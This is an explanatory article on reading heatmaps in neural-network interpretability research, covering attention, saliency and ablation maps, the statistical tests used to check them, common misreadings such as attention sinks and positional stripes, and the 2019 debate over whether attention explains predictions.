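# Heatmaps in interpretability research and the statistical tests that check them

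## What the maps show and what a statistical test adds

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Researchers present much of their evidence as heatmaps, which are grids where each cell's colour represents a number. A heatmap may show which words a language model linked to which other words, which pixels most affected an image classifier's answer, or which parts of a network a task depends on. Researchers then infer a claim from the bright cells, for instance that one part of the network finds the subject of a sentence. A statistical test estimates how often an equally striking pattern would appear if the claim were false.

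*High-Dimensional Statistics (2026)*, a survey of open problems in statistics, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an explanation of a network's inner workings is complete, minimal or general.

### Inside a transformer

Most of these maps come from transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and small patches in an image. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that initially represents the token itself. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a result from them and adds it back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

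A layer consists of attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and a block of neurons, which then works on each position separately. The smaller version of BERT, a 2018 text model that much of the early research examined, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can treat a single head as a unit and give it its own cell in a map.

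At each position $i$ a head multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ it may look at, turns the scores into shares, and uses the shares to mix the values:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

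Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a manageable range. The left-hand formula is the softmax, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. Suppose the scaled scores at the last word of "the dog barks" are 0 for "the", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "barks". Their exponentials are 1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The mixture at "barks" is then about two-thirds the value vector of "dog". Another matrix converts this mixture into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. When researchers write that a head "attends to" a word, they mean only that the word's attention weight is large.

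An attention map shows the attention weights, which determine where information comes from, but leaves out the value and output matrices, which affect what information is moved. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) therefore cautions that attention indicates where information may travel, but not always what that information is or whether the final prediction needs it.

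### What one cell means

In an attention map for one head, the rows and columns are both the tokens of the input, and the cell in row $i$, column $j$ holds the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. Each row sums to 1, so the brighter one cell is, the less weight is left for the others in its row. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) uses maps of this form.

Other displays compress the grid. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool from the AI company Anthropic, colours each token by the largest weight it gives to any position or, after a keystroke, by the largest weight it receives. For the same head, a word can be dark in one view and bright in the other. Rescaling also changes what a colour means. *WISH* (2026), a method for models that process images and text together, produces a heatmap over image patches for a chosen word and rescales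 it so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. A bright patch is then bright relative to the rest of its own map, and equally bright patches in two maps may have very different raw values.

An activation map shows how strongly a neuron responds at each token, or at each position in an image. It can also show the response of a learned feature, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons extracted by a separate procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron for "blue". Its activation is large wherever the word "blue" appears and close to zero elsewhere, and changing the activation pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related ideas. A map can show where the neuron responds, but not how changing its activation affects the output. Even establishing where it responds requires a wide range of inputs, because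 single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

Saliency maps go back to the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the score $S_c(I)$ that an image classifier gives to class $c$ for image $I$. They approximated the score near that image by a linear function and took the slope at each pixel:

$$M_{ij}=\max_{\text{colour channels}}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|$$

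A cell therefore measures how fast the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The absolute value discards the direction, so a bright cell may mark a pixel whose brightening would lower the score. Grad-CAM, a popular variant that *Introduction to Computer Vision (2026)* describes, takes the grids of activations in a late layer, weights each grid by its average gradient for the class, adds them up and keeps only the positive part. A bright cell in a Grad-CAM map counts in favour of the class, but it covers a region of the image instead of one pixel.

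The last kind of map has layers down one side and heads along the other, and each cell estimates how much the task depends on one head. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew one for a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles in a collider as coming from top quarks or from lighter particles. They set the output of each of its 16 heads to zero in turn, a form of ablation, and recorded how far the model's preference for "top quark" fell. They repeated this for five training runs from different random starting points and printed the mean and standard deviation in every cell. The second head of the first layer scored 1.49 ± 0.05. They took the six highest-scoring heads as their candidate circuit, a subset of components said to carry out the task.

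A second grid in the same paper plots a different measure of importance, and all ten heads outside the candidate circuit appear as zero. Rai and Ganguly never measured these heads; they set the cells to zero by convention. They state this in the caption, but a reader who looked only at the colours would think the heads had been tested and found unimportant.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

Researchers call a component spurious for two quite different reasons.

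One possibility is that the component has no such role and the map is an artefact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using a standard analysis. The paper runs a similar test on a BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. It correlates the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each review was positive. Without a correction for the number of cells tested, some cells pass the usual significance threshold and appear coloured on the map. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real? (2025)* uses "spurious" in much the same way, for learned features that only look interpretable.

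The other reason is that the component is real but responds to a misleading cue in the data. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand might have a neuron that responds to grass and raises the score for "cow". Removing the neuron would change the classifier's answers, and a network with random weights would have no neuron that reliably did the same. The map correctly shows what the neuron responds to, but the network has learned a shortcut. Testing it on photographs of cows on beaches would expose the shortcut.

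The two problems overlap when the label on the map overstates what a component does. The grass neuron raises the cow score, for example, but a researcher would be wrong to say that it detects cows. Statistical tests of heatmaps deal mainly with artefacts, and the unqualified term "spurious component" means a component credited with a role it does not have.

### A test on twenty sentences

An attention head that seems to track grammar may only be attending to the previous word. Suppose that, at the verb, a head gives its largest attention weight to the subject in 14 out of 20 sentences. Subjects often stand right before their verbs, so a rule that always picked the previous word would also find many of them. Suppose it found the subject in half of all such sentences.

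The null hypothesis is the dull explanation stated precisely: the head finds the subject with probability one half, as the fixed-position rule does. The test statistic is the single number on which the researcher has agreed in advance to judge the matter, here the count of successes. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a count at least as extreme as the one observed. With 20 independent sentences it comes from the binomial distribution:

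$$P(X\ge 14)=\sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20}=\frac{60{,}460}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.058$$

So a head that only followed the position rule would score 14 or better in about one of every 17 sets of 20 sentences. This calculation counts only high scores. A researcher who would have been just as interested in a head that *avoids* subjects must also count scores of 6 or fewer, which doubles the p-value to 0.115. Rai and Ganguly probably also counted only one direction in their first grid, where asterisks mark heads significant at two standard deviations. One head scored −0.113 ± 0.054, slightly more than two standard deviations below zero. Counting both directions would have given it an asterisk, but it has none.

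By convention, many researchers declare a finding when the p-value is below 0.05. Fourteen successes just miss this threshold, and fifteen meet it with a p-value of 0.021. If the researcher requires at least fifteen successes, a head that only follows the position rule will still produce a false positive 2.1 percent of the time. The test is more likely to miss a real effect. If the head does find the subject 70 percent of the time, it would reach fifteen successes in only 42 percent of samples, a rate known as the test's power. Using forty sentences and requiring at least 26 successes would raise the power to about 81 percent.

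Low power makes a negative result hard to interpret. *What Would Falsify It? (2026)* includes a test of whether a few components account for most of an effect. The test compares the top-ranked components with a random set of the same size. A ratio near one could mean that the effect is spread widely or that the measurement is too coarse to locate it, so the paper requires a check of power on separate data before anyone interprets the ratio.

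The effect size is how big the difference is, regardless of the number of sentences tested. Here it is 20 percentage points, 70 percent against 50. A p-value depends on both the effect size and the number of sentences. If the head succeeded in 140 sentences out of 200, the effect size would be the same, but the p-value would drop below one in a hundred million. A head that succeeded in 10,200 out of 20,000 would have a p-value of about 0.002 for an advantage of one percentage point, which hardly anyone would care about. It also helps to report a confidence interval. The usual 95 percent interval for 14 out of 20 runs from about 46 to 88 percent, which is consistent with a head that has no advantage over the position rule and with one that is very good at finding subjects.

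People misread p-values so often that in 2016 the American Statistical Association published six principles on their use, which Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists. One is that a p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis under study is true. The 0.058 therefore does not mean there is a 5.8 percent chance that the head merely follows a position rule. A much smaller value would not have established that the head tracks subjects either. It would have ruled out one rival explanation, but a head that always picked the first noun in the sentence might pass the same test. If the 20 sentences all came from one template, they would also not be 20 independent trials.

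The p-value also doesn't show whether the model uses what the head picks out. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN (2026)*, a study of a transformer for data tables, found that removing a first-layer head with sharply concentrated attention had no large effect, while removing another head in the same layer did. The test result holds only for sentences like those in the sample. Earlier work had studied one head for tracking the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that across ordinary data it also linked the two halves of split years such as 1776, and the pieces of long words.

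Calculating a p-value requires knowing what results look like when the null hypothesis holds, and a heatmap alone doesn't show this. Kovaleva and colleagues measured the average attention that each of BERT's 144 heads gave to pairs of words that annotators had linked by meaning, across 473 sentences. Two heads, at 0.201 and 0.209, exceeded the 99th percentile. But one or two values in any list of 144 different numbers will lie above the 99th percentile, so this result identifies the top heads without showing that they were unusual. Kovaleva and colleagues call their evidence limited, which seems right. For a real comparison, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same method on the same architecture with random weights.

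*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) compared BERT's heads with a position rule on newspaper sentences with marked-up grammar. For each grammatical relation, it reported the best head and the best rule of the form "always pick the word so many places away". The best head found a direct object's verb 86.8 percent of the time, against 40.0 percent for the best rule. The gap was much smaller for finding a subject's verb, at 58.5 percent against 45.5. For nouns that modify other nouns, as "stock" does in "stock market", the best head scored 70.4 percent, and always picking the next word scored 70.2. A fair p-value would have to allow for the search through 144 heads. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of work on BERT, compared two such studies and reported that both found heads that beat the position rule for objects, but their evidence on subjects differed.

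## Why a map can look right for the wrong reason

A head that always picks the neighbouring word can seem to follow grammar, because related words often stand side by side. There are several other ways to misread an attention map, and most of them leave a mark that a reader can learn to recognise. (Saliency maps have problems of their own, such as copying the edges in the input image.)

### Bright cells that contribute little

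An attention map leaves out the value vectors, so a bright cell may add almost nothing to the head's output. Suppose a head gives weight 0.90 to the first token of a text, whose value vector has length 0.05, and weight 0.10 to a later word, whose value vector has length 4. The first token is nine times as bright on the map, but it contributes at most 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, about a ninth of the later word's maximum of 0.10 × 4 = 0.40.

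The reason for "at most" is the triangle inequality, which *One Token Is Enough* (2026) applies to attention heads. The mixture can never be longer than the weighted lengths of the value vectors added together:

$$\|o_i\|\le\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

An attention heatmap shows a head's attention weights but not the lengths of the value vectors they multiply. A head that puts nearly all its weight on tokens with very short value vectors barely changes the residual stream, even if its heatmap is bright.

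Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed plotting the length $\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|$ instead of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, where $f(x_j)$ is the vector of token $j$ after the head's value and output matrices. They ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. BERT's input format places a separator token after each paragraph, and Clark and colleagues had found that these separators attract very large weights, although changing the weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. When Kobayashi and colleagues included vector length, the separators' contribution was generally small. The rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its vector $f(x_j)$ was −0.69, so large weights were largely cancelled by short vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for other tokens. A map of the weights alone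 is therefore most misleading at separators and punctuation. Ordinary words need some correction too, since common words tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones.

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98 percent of heads. The softmax makes each row of weights add up to 1, so a head's weight must go somewhere even when no token has useful information. Weight on a token with a short value vector adds fairly little to the head's output.

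*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how sinks form. In a few tokens, some coordinates of the residual vector grow extremely large. The network rescales each vector before the heads use it, which shrinks all the other coordinates to almost nothing. The resulting vector is nearly the same whatever the token was, so the heads have a fixed target. Image transformers have similar outliers, often in patches of plain background. *BOS Summary* (2026) notes that these outliers led designers to add register tokens, extra tokens that belong to no part of the image. A sink appears in a text map as a bright vertical stripe, because almost every row gives weight to the same column, and in an image as isolated bright squares on a patch of sky or a bare wall.

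The worked example exaggerates the difference in length. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vector at the sink is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. If it were 10 times shorter, the first token in the example would contribute slightly less than the other word (0.36 against 0.40), but if it were 3 times shorter, the first token would contribute more (1.2 against 0.40). So a researcher has to measure the lengths rather than just cross out the first column.

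Direction matters as well, because value vectors can cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each token pushes the output $o_i$ in the direction it finally takes:

$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

The vector $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector multiplied by the output matrix, and the cosine ranges from 1 for vectors in the same direction to −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Within a head, the contributions at each position add up to 1, but individual contributions can be negative. Suppose two tokens each have weight 0.5 and their values are 4 and −3. The weighted values are 2 and −1.5, so the output is 0.5, and dividing by it gives contributions of 4 and −3. An attention map would show the two tokens as equally bright cells, even though their contributions have opposite signs.

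In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for 45 percent of the variation in these contributions among tokens after the first, and 8 percent at the first token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also deleted the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest and checked how much worse four language models became at predicting text. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best and raw attention weights worst. They excluded sinks from this comparison, so it applies to ordinary tokens.

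Their results also count against dismissing sinks altogether. The sink's value vector tends to point slightly away from the others. As they shrank this vector towards zero in the layers with sinks, the model's predictions steadily worsened. They suggest that the sink cancels the small contributions that accumulate from many weakly attended words.

A dark cell can also mislead. The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a small transformer trained to look up one bit in a memory, given its address. Flipping that bit changed the output about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent for any other bit. With a small memory, the attention maps showed the lookup clearly. With a larger one, the final position barely attended to the correct memory cell for most addresses, although the model was still reading it.

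### Different maps with the same output

Even when the value vectors are known, several attention maps can produce the same output. Take three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5), which leave out the middle token, give 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the weights (0, 1, 0), which use only the middle token, also give 2. Later layers receive only the 2, so both maps have the same effect on them. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) also both give 2.

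In general, adding a change $\delta_j$ to each weight leaves the output as it was if

$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

The second condition keeps the sum of the weights at 1. If each value vector has $d_v$ numbers, the two conditions give $d_v+1$ equations with one unknown per token, so a nonzero solution always exists when the text has more than $d_v+1$ tokens. Softmax weights are all positive, and a small enough change keeps them positive. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used this argument in *On Identifiability in Transformers* to prove that attention weights are not identifiable in long texts, meaning that the head's output does not determine them. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so the proof covers any input of 66 tokens or more. In a 128-token passage, the weights can change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the output.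 Single sentences are usually too short for the proof to apply.

The map still shows exactly which weights the head computed. But many other maps would have given the same output, so the prediction cannot confirm the explanation that this one suggests. Brunner and colleagues showed that other valid weights exist, but the head's own queries and keys may be unable to produce them. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts an alternative only if the head could have computed it.

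Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts from each row the part that has no effect on the output. This removed the peak of attention on separators in BERT's middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from vector lengths. But the corrected weights are hard to read. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, both maps reduce to about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These weights sum to 0.86, and the largest goes to the third token, which had no weight in one of the original maps. Effective weights can also be negative or greater than 1, as *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) points out. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that such weights are no longer shares of anything. Brunner and colleagues had already acknowledged this in 2019, but suggested that the signs may be informative.

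Whole networks can also do the same task with different attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied transformers that learn to process correctly nested brackets. They proved that one layer's attention can be "nearly randomized" while the network still does the task, and in their experiments ordinary training led to vastly different solutions. Brackets are much simpler than English, so these results may not show how much language models vary, but they do show that good performance is no evidence for a particular attention pattern.

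### Stripes from position and the mask

Most current language models generate text from left to right, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This restriction, called the causal mask, blacks out everything above the diagonal of the map and brightens the left side. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over the available positions, so that row $i$ has $1/i$ in each unmasked cell. In a text of 20 tokens, the first token receives $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{20}\approx 3.60$ and the last receives 0.05. A chart of attention received would slope steeply downwards from left to right, whatever the words were.

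Cunningham and Muça Cirone average each token's score over only the positions that can attend to it. This reduces the slope but does not remove it. For the head that attends equally to every token available to it, the averages would be 0.18 for the first token and 0.05 for the last.

Diagonal stripes in an attention map can come from the distance between tokens. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the attention scores then depend partly on positional information that is absent from the residual stream. Suppose a head's scores fall by 1 with each token back, regardless of the words. In a long text, its weights would be about 0.63 on the current token, 0.23 on the one before and 0.09 on the one before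 that. The map would show a bright diagonal that fades to the left.

A diagonal stripe stays in place when the sentence changes, whereas the bright cells of a head that tracked subjects would move with the subjects. The model may still have learned the diagonal. BERT has no causal mask, and nothing in its design favours nearby words, yet Brunner and colleagues found that the closest neighbours contributed most to each position in the first, middle and last layers. It is a mistake to label this preference for nearby words as a grammatical relation.

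### Positions that no longer stand for one word

The labels along the edges of an attention map are the words of the input, but only the first layer works on vectors that represent those words alone. If a first-layer head at "barks" puts two-thirds of its attention on "dog", the vector at "barks" then contains information about both words. A later head that attends to this position may be using information about either word, and the map will show "barks" in both cases.

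Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLMs Explain't* when they tried to use attention maps to learn how language models relate a word such as "Labradoodle" to "dog". They found that by the middle layers, each position's vector had become substantially less similar to the original vector of its word. They also shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and report that the resulting maps "still appeared linguistically structured". They concluded that attention patterns cannot be treated as stable relations between words.

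The result from the perturbed maps is striking, but it rests on the kind of visual impression that the paper warns against. Abdelhalim and colleagues give no numbers for how structured the maps looked before and after perturbation, and they don't report who judged the maps or whether the judges knew which ones had been perturbed. The result is still believable, because sinks and diagonals don't depend on the words and would probably survive shuffling.

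In 2019, Brunner and colleagues measured how much BERT mixes information between tokens by using gradients to estimate each input token's influence on the vector at each position. A position's own token had a median share of 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. It was still the largest single influence at about 70 percent of positions in the last two layers. They then trained a linear map to recover the original token from the last layer's vector, and it succeeded 93 percent of the time. The map chose only among the tokens of the same input, 58 on average, so guessing would have been right about 2 percent of the time.

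This qualifies the conclusion of Abdelhalim and colleagues. When Brunner and colleagues compared vectors directly, without the trained map, they too recovered fewer and fewer tokens after the fourth layer. A falling similarity can therefore mean that the network has re-encoded a word's identity rather than lost it. In BERT, at least, a label on a deep layer's heatmap is usually right about which word the position came from, but it is a poor guide to what information a head takes from that position.

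### Choices made in the plot

Researchers often rescale a map so that its largest value gets the brightest colour. Suppose two maps show how far a model's score falls when a researcher removes each of four heads:

| Head | Map A | Map B | Either map, divided by its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.012 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each heatmap is scaled to its own maximum, two maps can look identical in print even if the effects in one are a hundred times as large and those in the other might be pure noise. Rescaling the minimum to 0 as well, as *WISH* does, can make nearly equal values look very different. If a head spreads its attention almost evenly over 20 tokens, with weights from 0.049 to 0.051, the rescaled row runs from black to full brightness.

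The colour scale also affects which patterns are visible. If an attention sink has a weight of 0.90, the remaining weights sum to 0.10 and all look black on a linear scale. A logarithmic scale makes the difference between 0.001 and 0.01 as visible as the difference between 0.01 and 0.1, so patterns appear among tiny weights. Either scale can be reasonable if the figure includes a colour bar and maps meant for comparison use the same one.

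Abdelhalim and colleagues list averaging over heads, layers or both as standard practice. Suppose one of 12 heads gives the subject a weight of 0.90 and the other 11 give it 0.05. The average is about 0.12, the same as if all 12 heads gave it 0.12. An average also counts every head equally, because each head's weights add up to 1 however much it changes the residual stream. Cunningham and Muça Cirone avoid this by dividing the contributions by the combined output of all heads in the layer. Averaging over layers adds the problem of mixing, because the same position holds different information in each layer.

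Finally, a printed map may look right because someone picked it from a large number of maps. Running 100 sentences through BERT's 144 heads yields 14,400 maps, and a few will probably match almost any linguistic idea. As a simple safeguard, Cunningham and Muça Cirone chose the heads and layers for their opening figure at random. Choosing a striking region and then testing it on the same data leads to selection bias, which needs a separate correction.

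### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 two pairs of researchers publicly disagreed over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Both pairs studied bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the network predicts from that average.

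Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, the measure behind saliency maps, and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For an LSTM, the average $\tau$ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Attention agreed similarly weakly with a ranking based on how much the prediction changed when each word was removed. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging, the agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement was weaker in the LSTM because each of its vectors can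 contain information from the whole text.

"Attention is not Explanation" reports that when each text's attention weights were shuffled 100 times, the prediction often hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the attention. The paper also describes a search for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction almost the same. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", with a predicted score of 0.01 in both cases. One exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital records. The model seemed to rely on a few telling words in the positive cases, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

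Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not ground truth for importance either, that unimportant words may add noise to $\tau$, and that the network's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the alternative maps. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only one.

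"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. A model that sorted news stories into world and business scored 0.960 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, when every word had equal weight, and 0.964 with learned attention. Shuffling the attention weights of such a model therefore reveals little. The paper then compared models retrained from eight random starting points. For hospital records without diabetes, attention already varied widely between these runs, so the alternative maps for that group were less remarkable.

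Their main experiment trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. For each text they minimised

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the difference between the two models' predictions, the second measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. Such models exist. On film reviews, one adversary scored 0.906, on par with the original, while its attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but to a much smaller extent than Jain and Wallace's experiments had implied.

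"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) also tested attention weights in a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversary, a model trained to match the LSTM's predictions using different attention. The original weights did better on three of four datasets and tied on the fourth. This suggests that learned attention tends to mark words that are useful for the task, but it doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words, since it might have reached its own predictions in some other way.

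Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what people want from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a human reader, and a faithful one matches how the model reached its output. Attention maps can be plausible without being faithful, and Wiegreffe and Pinter warned against treating them as the only faithful explanation.

Later work found that how hard it is to build an adversary depends on the model's training and the task. According to *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), it is harder when the model has also learned to predict hidden words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial method failed to produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In 2024, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*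 found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

By then most of the argument had moved to transformers, where many heads work side by side and information can bypass any of them through the residual stream. The 2019 experiments do not carry over directly, although the proofs by Brunner and Wen and their colleagues make a similar point about non-uniqueness. Both sides of the original dispute accepted that different attention maps can accompany the same prediction, and this has held up, so a map alone cannot establish why a model made it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how researchers came to use maps to form hypotheses and then test them by changing the heads themselves. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which still calls the question contested,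 takes this approach with GPT-2, OPT and two LLaMA models. It shifts 16 to 24 percent of the attention to other tokens and checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

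## Turning a visible pattern into a claim that can be tested

A claim such as "this head tracks subjects" is nearly impossible to refute because it doesn't specify in which texts the head does so, how often, or compared with what. A researcher can answer any counterexample by narrowing the claim. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, criticizes statements such as "this head is an induction head" for the same reason. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to the word that followed it. A sceptic can't tell from such a statement whether the researcher found a mechanism or made up a story about noise. The paper's remedy is to set numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim fails if it misses its threshold and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one.

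### A head that attends to the odd one out

Luger and colleagues turned a puzzling map into a claim that could be tested by counting. They were studying a middle-layer attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. HeadVis lists the words that a head most strongly attends from and to, and for this head both lists were mostly places, with some people and teams. The maps made little sense. In one text, "Knicks" attended to "Kidd" but "Nets" did not, although most fans associate the basketball player Jason Kidd with the Nets. In another, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") gave 0.87 of its attention to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

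The Kidd example suggested that the head might attend to whatever does *not* belong. The researchers first tried this idea on a few sentences of their own. "Madrid" attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did, and "Europe" attended to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries. They then generated 185 new sentences that each listed five cities and ended with "are all cities in" and the name of a country. Four of the cities were in that country and one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

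A head that ignored nationality would rank the foreign city first in about one sentence in five, or 37 of the 185. The actual number was about 181, and the binomial probability of getting at least that many is below $10^{-100}$. That figure overstates the evidence, because the sentences share a template and probably reuse countries and cities. But even if they amounted to only ten independent trials, the probability of ten successes would be $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

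Position might explain the result. The write-up doesn't give the foreign city's place in the list, and if it always came last, a head that attended most to the nearest city would score 100 percent. A separate measurement makes this unlikely. Luger and colleagues computed the head's query vector for each country and its key vector for each city from short phrases that named one place at a time, so list position could not affect them. After they subtracted the averages, a country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of foreign cities. A negative cosine lowers the attention score, so the head seems to pick out the foreign city by lowering the scores of the country's own cities and leaving the foreign city's score almost unchanged. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

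The 185 sentences also cannot exclude the possibility that the head attends to the city least like the others in the list, whatever country comes at the end. Both this explanation and suppression predict that the foreign city gets the most attention in all 185. Their predictions differ for "Paris, Lyon, Munich, Nice and Lille are all cities in Germany", where suppression predicts little attention to Munich and the other explanation predicts a lot. The cosines favour suppression, but a batch of sentences like this one would have tested it directly.

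The count also depends only on how the cities rank by attention weight. A foreign city with a weight of 0.02 ranks above four cities with 0.01 each, even if an attention sink takes nearly all the remaining weight.

Luger and colleagues then went back to ordinary text and found that the pattern "isn't clean". Some of the examples on which the head was most active had nothing to do with places. Others showed attention between places in a single region, with no odd one out. They concluded that they had isolated part of what the head does with places. The 98 percent figure comes from sentences of one artificial form, and the researchers give no figure for ordinary text, where the rate might be much lower.

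They did make sense of the "Ivory" example. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". If the head suppresses matches, replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" should remove the attention, and it did fall from 0.87 to 0.08. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. A typical country with no link to the text therefore lowered the attention by 0.60, compared with 0.79 for Zambia. Part of that 0.60 is probably because the example stood out for its high weight. A fairer statistic would be Zambia's rank among all 53 countries. A country with no special relation to the text would have the lowest attention with probability 1/53, or about 0.019.

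### Descriptive, predictive and causal claims

A descriptive claim covers only the inputs that someone examined. An example is "In 98 percent of these 185 sentences, the foreign city received the most attention from the country's name." Another researcher can check this claim by recounting.

A predictive claim covers inputs that nobody has tried, so new inputs can prove it wrong. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two halves of split years. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the remaining three digits, and both the attention maps and an analysis of the learned features behind them suggested that the head linked the halves of all such years. When they tested each year in a fixed sentence, the strong attention stopped after 1986. The prediction was wrong for 13 of the 1,000 years, which could not be seen in either the maps or the feature analysis.

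"The model uses this head to notice which city is foreign" is a causal claim, and counting attention weights cannot establish it. A researcher would have to change the head and see whether the model's answers change as predicted. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on neuroscience to show how easily people slide into this kind of claim. Information can be present without being used. Researchers can read the category of an object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

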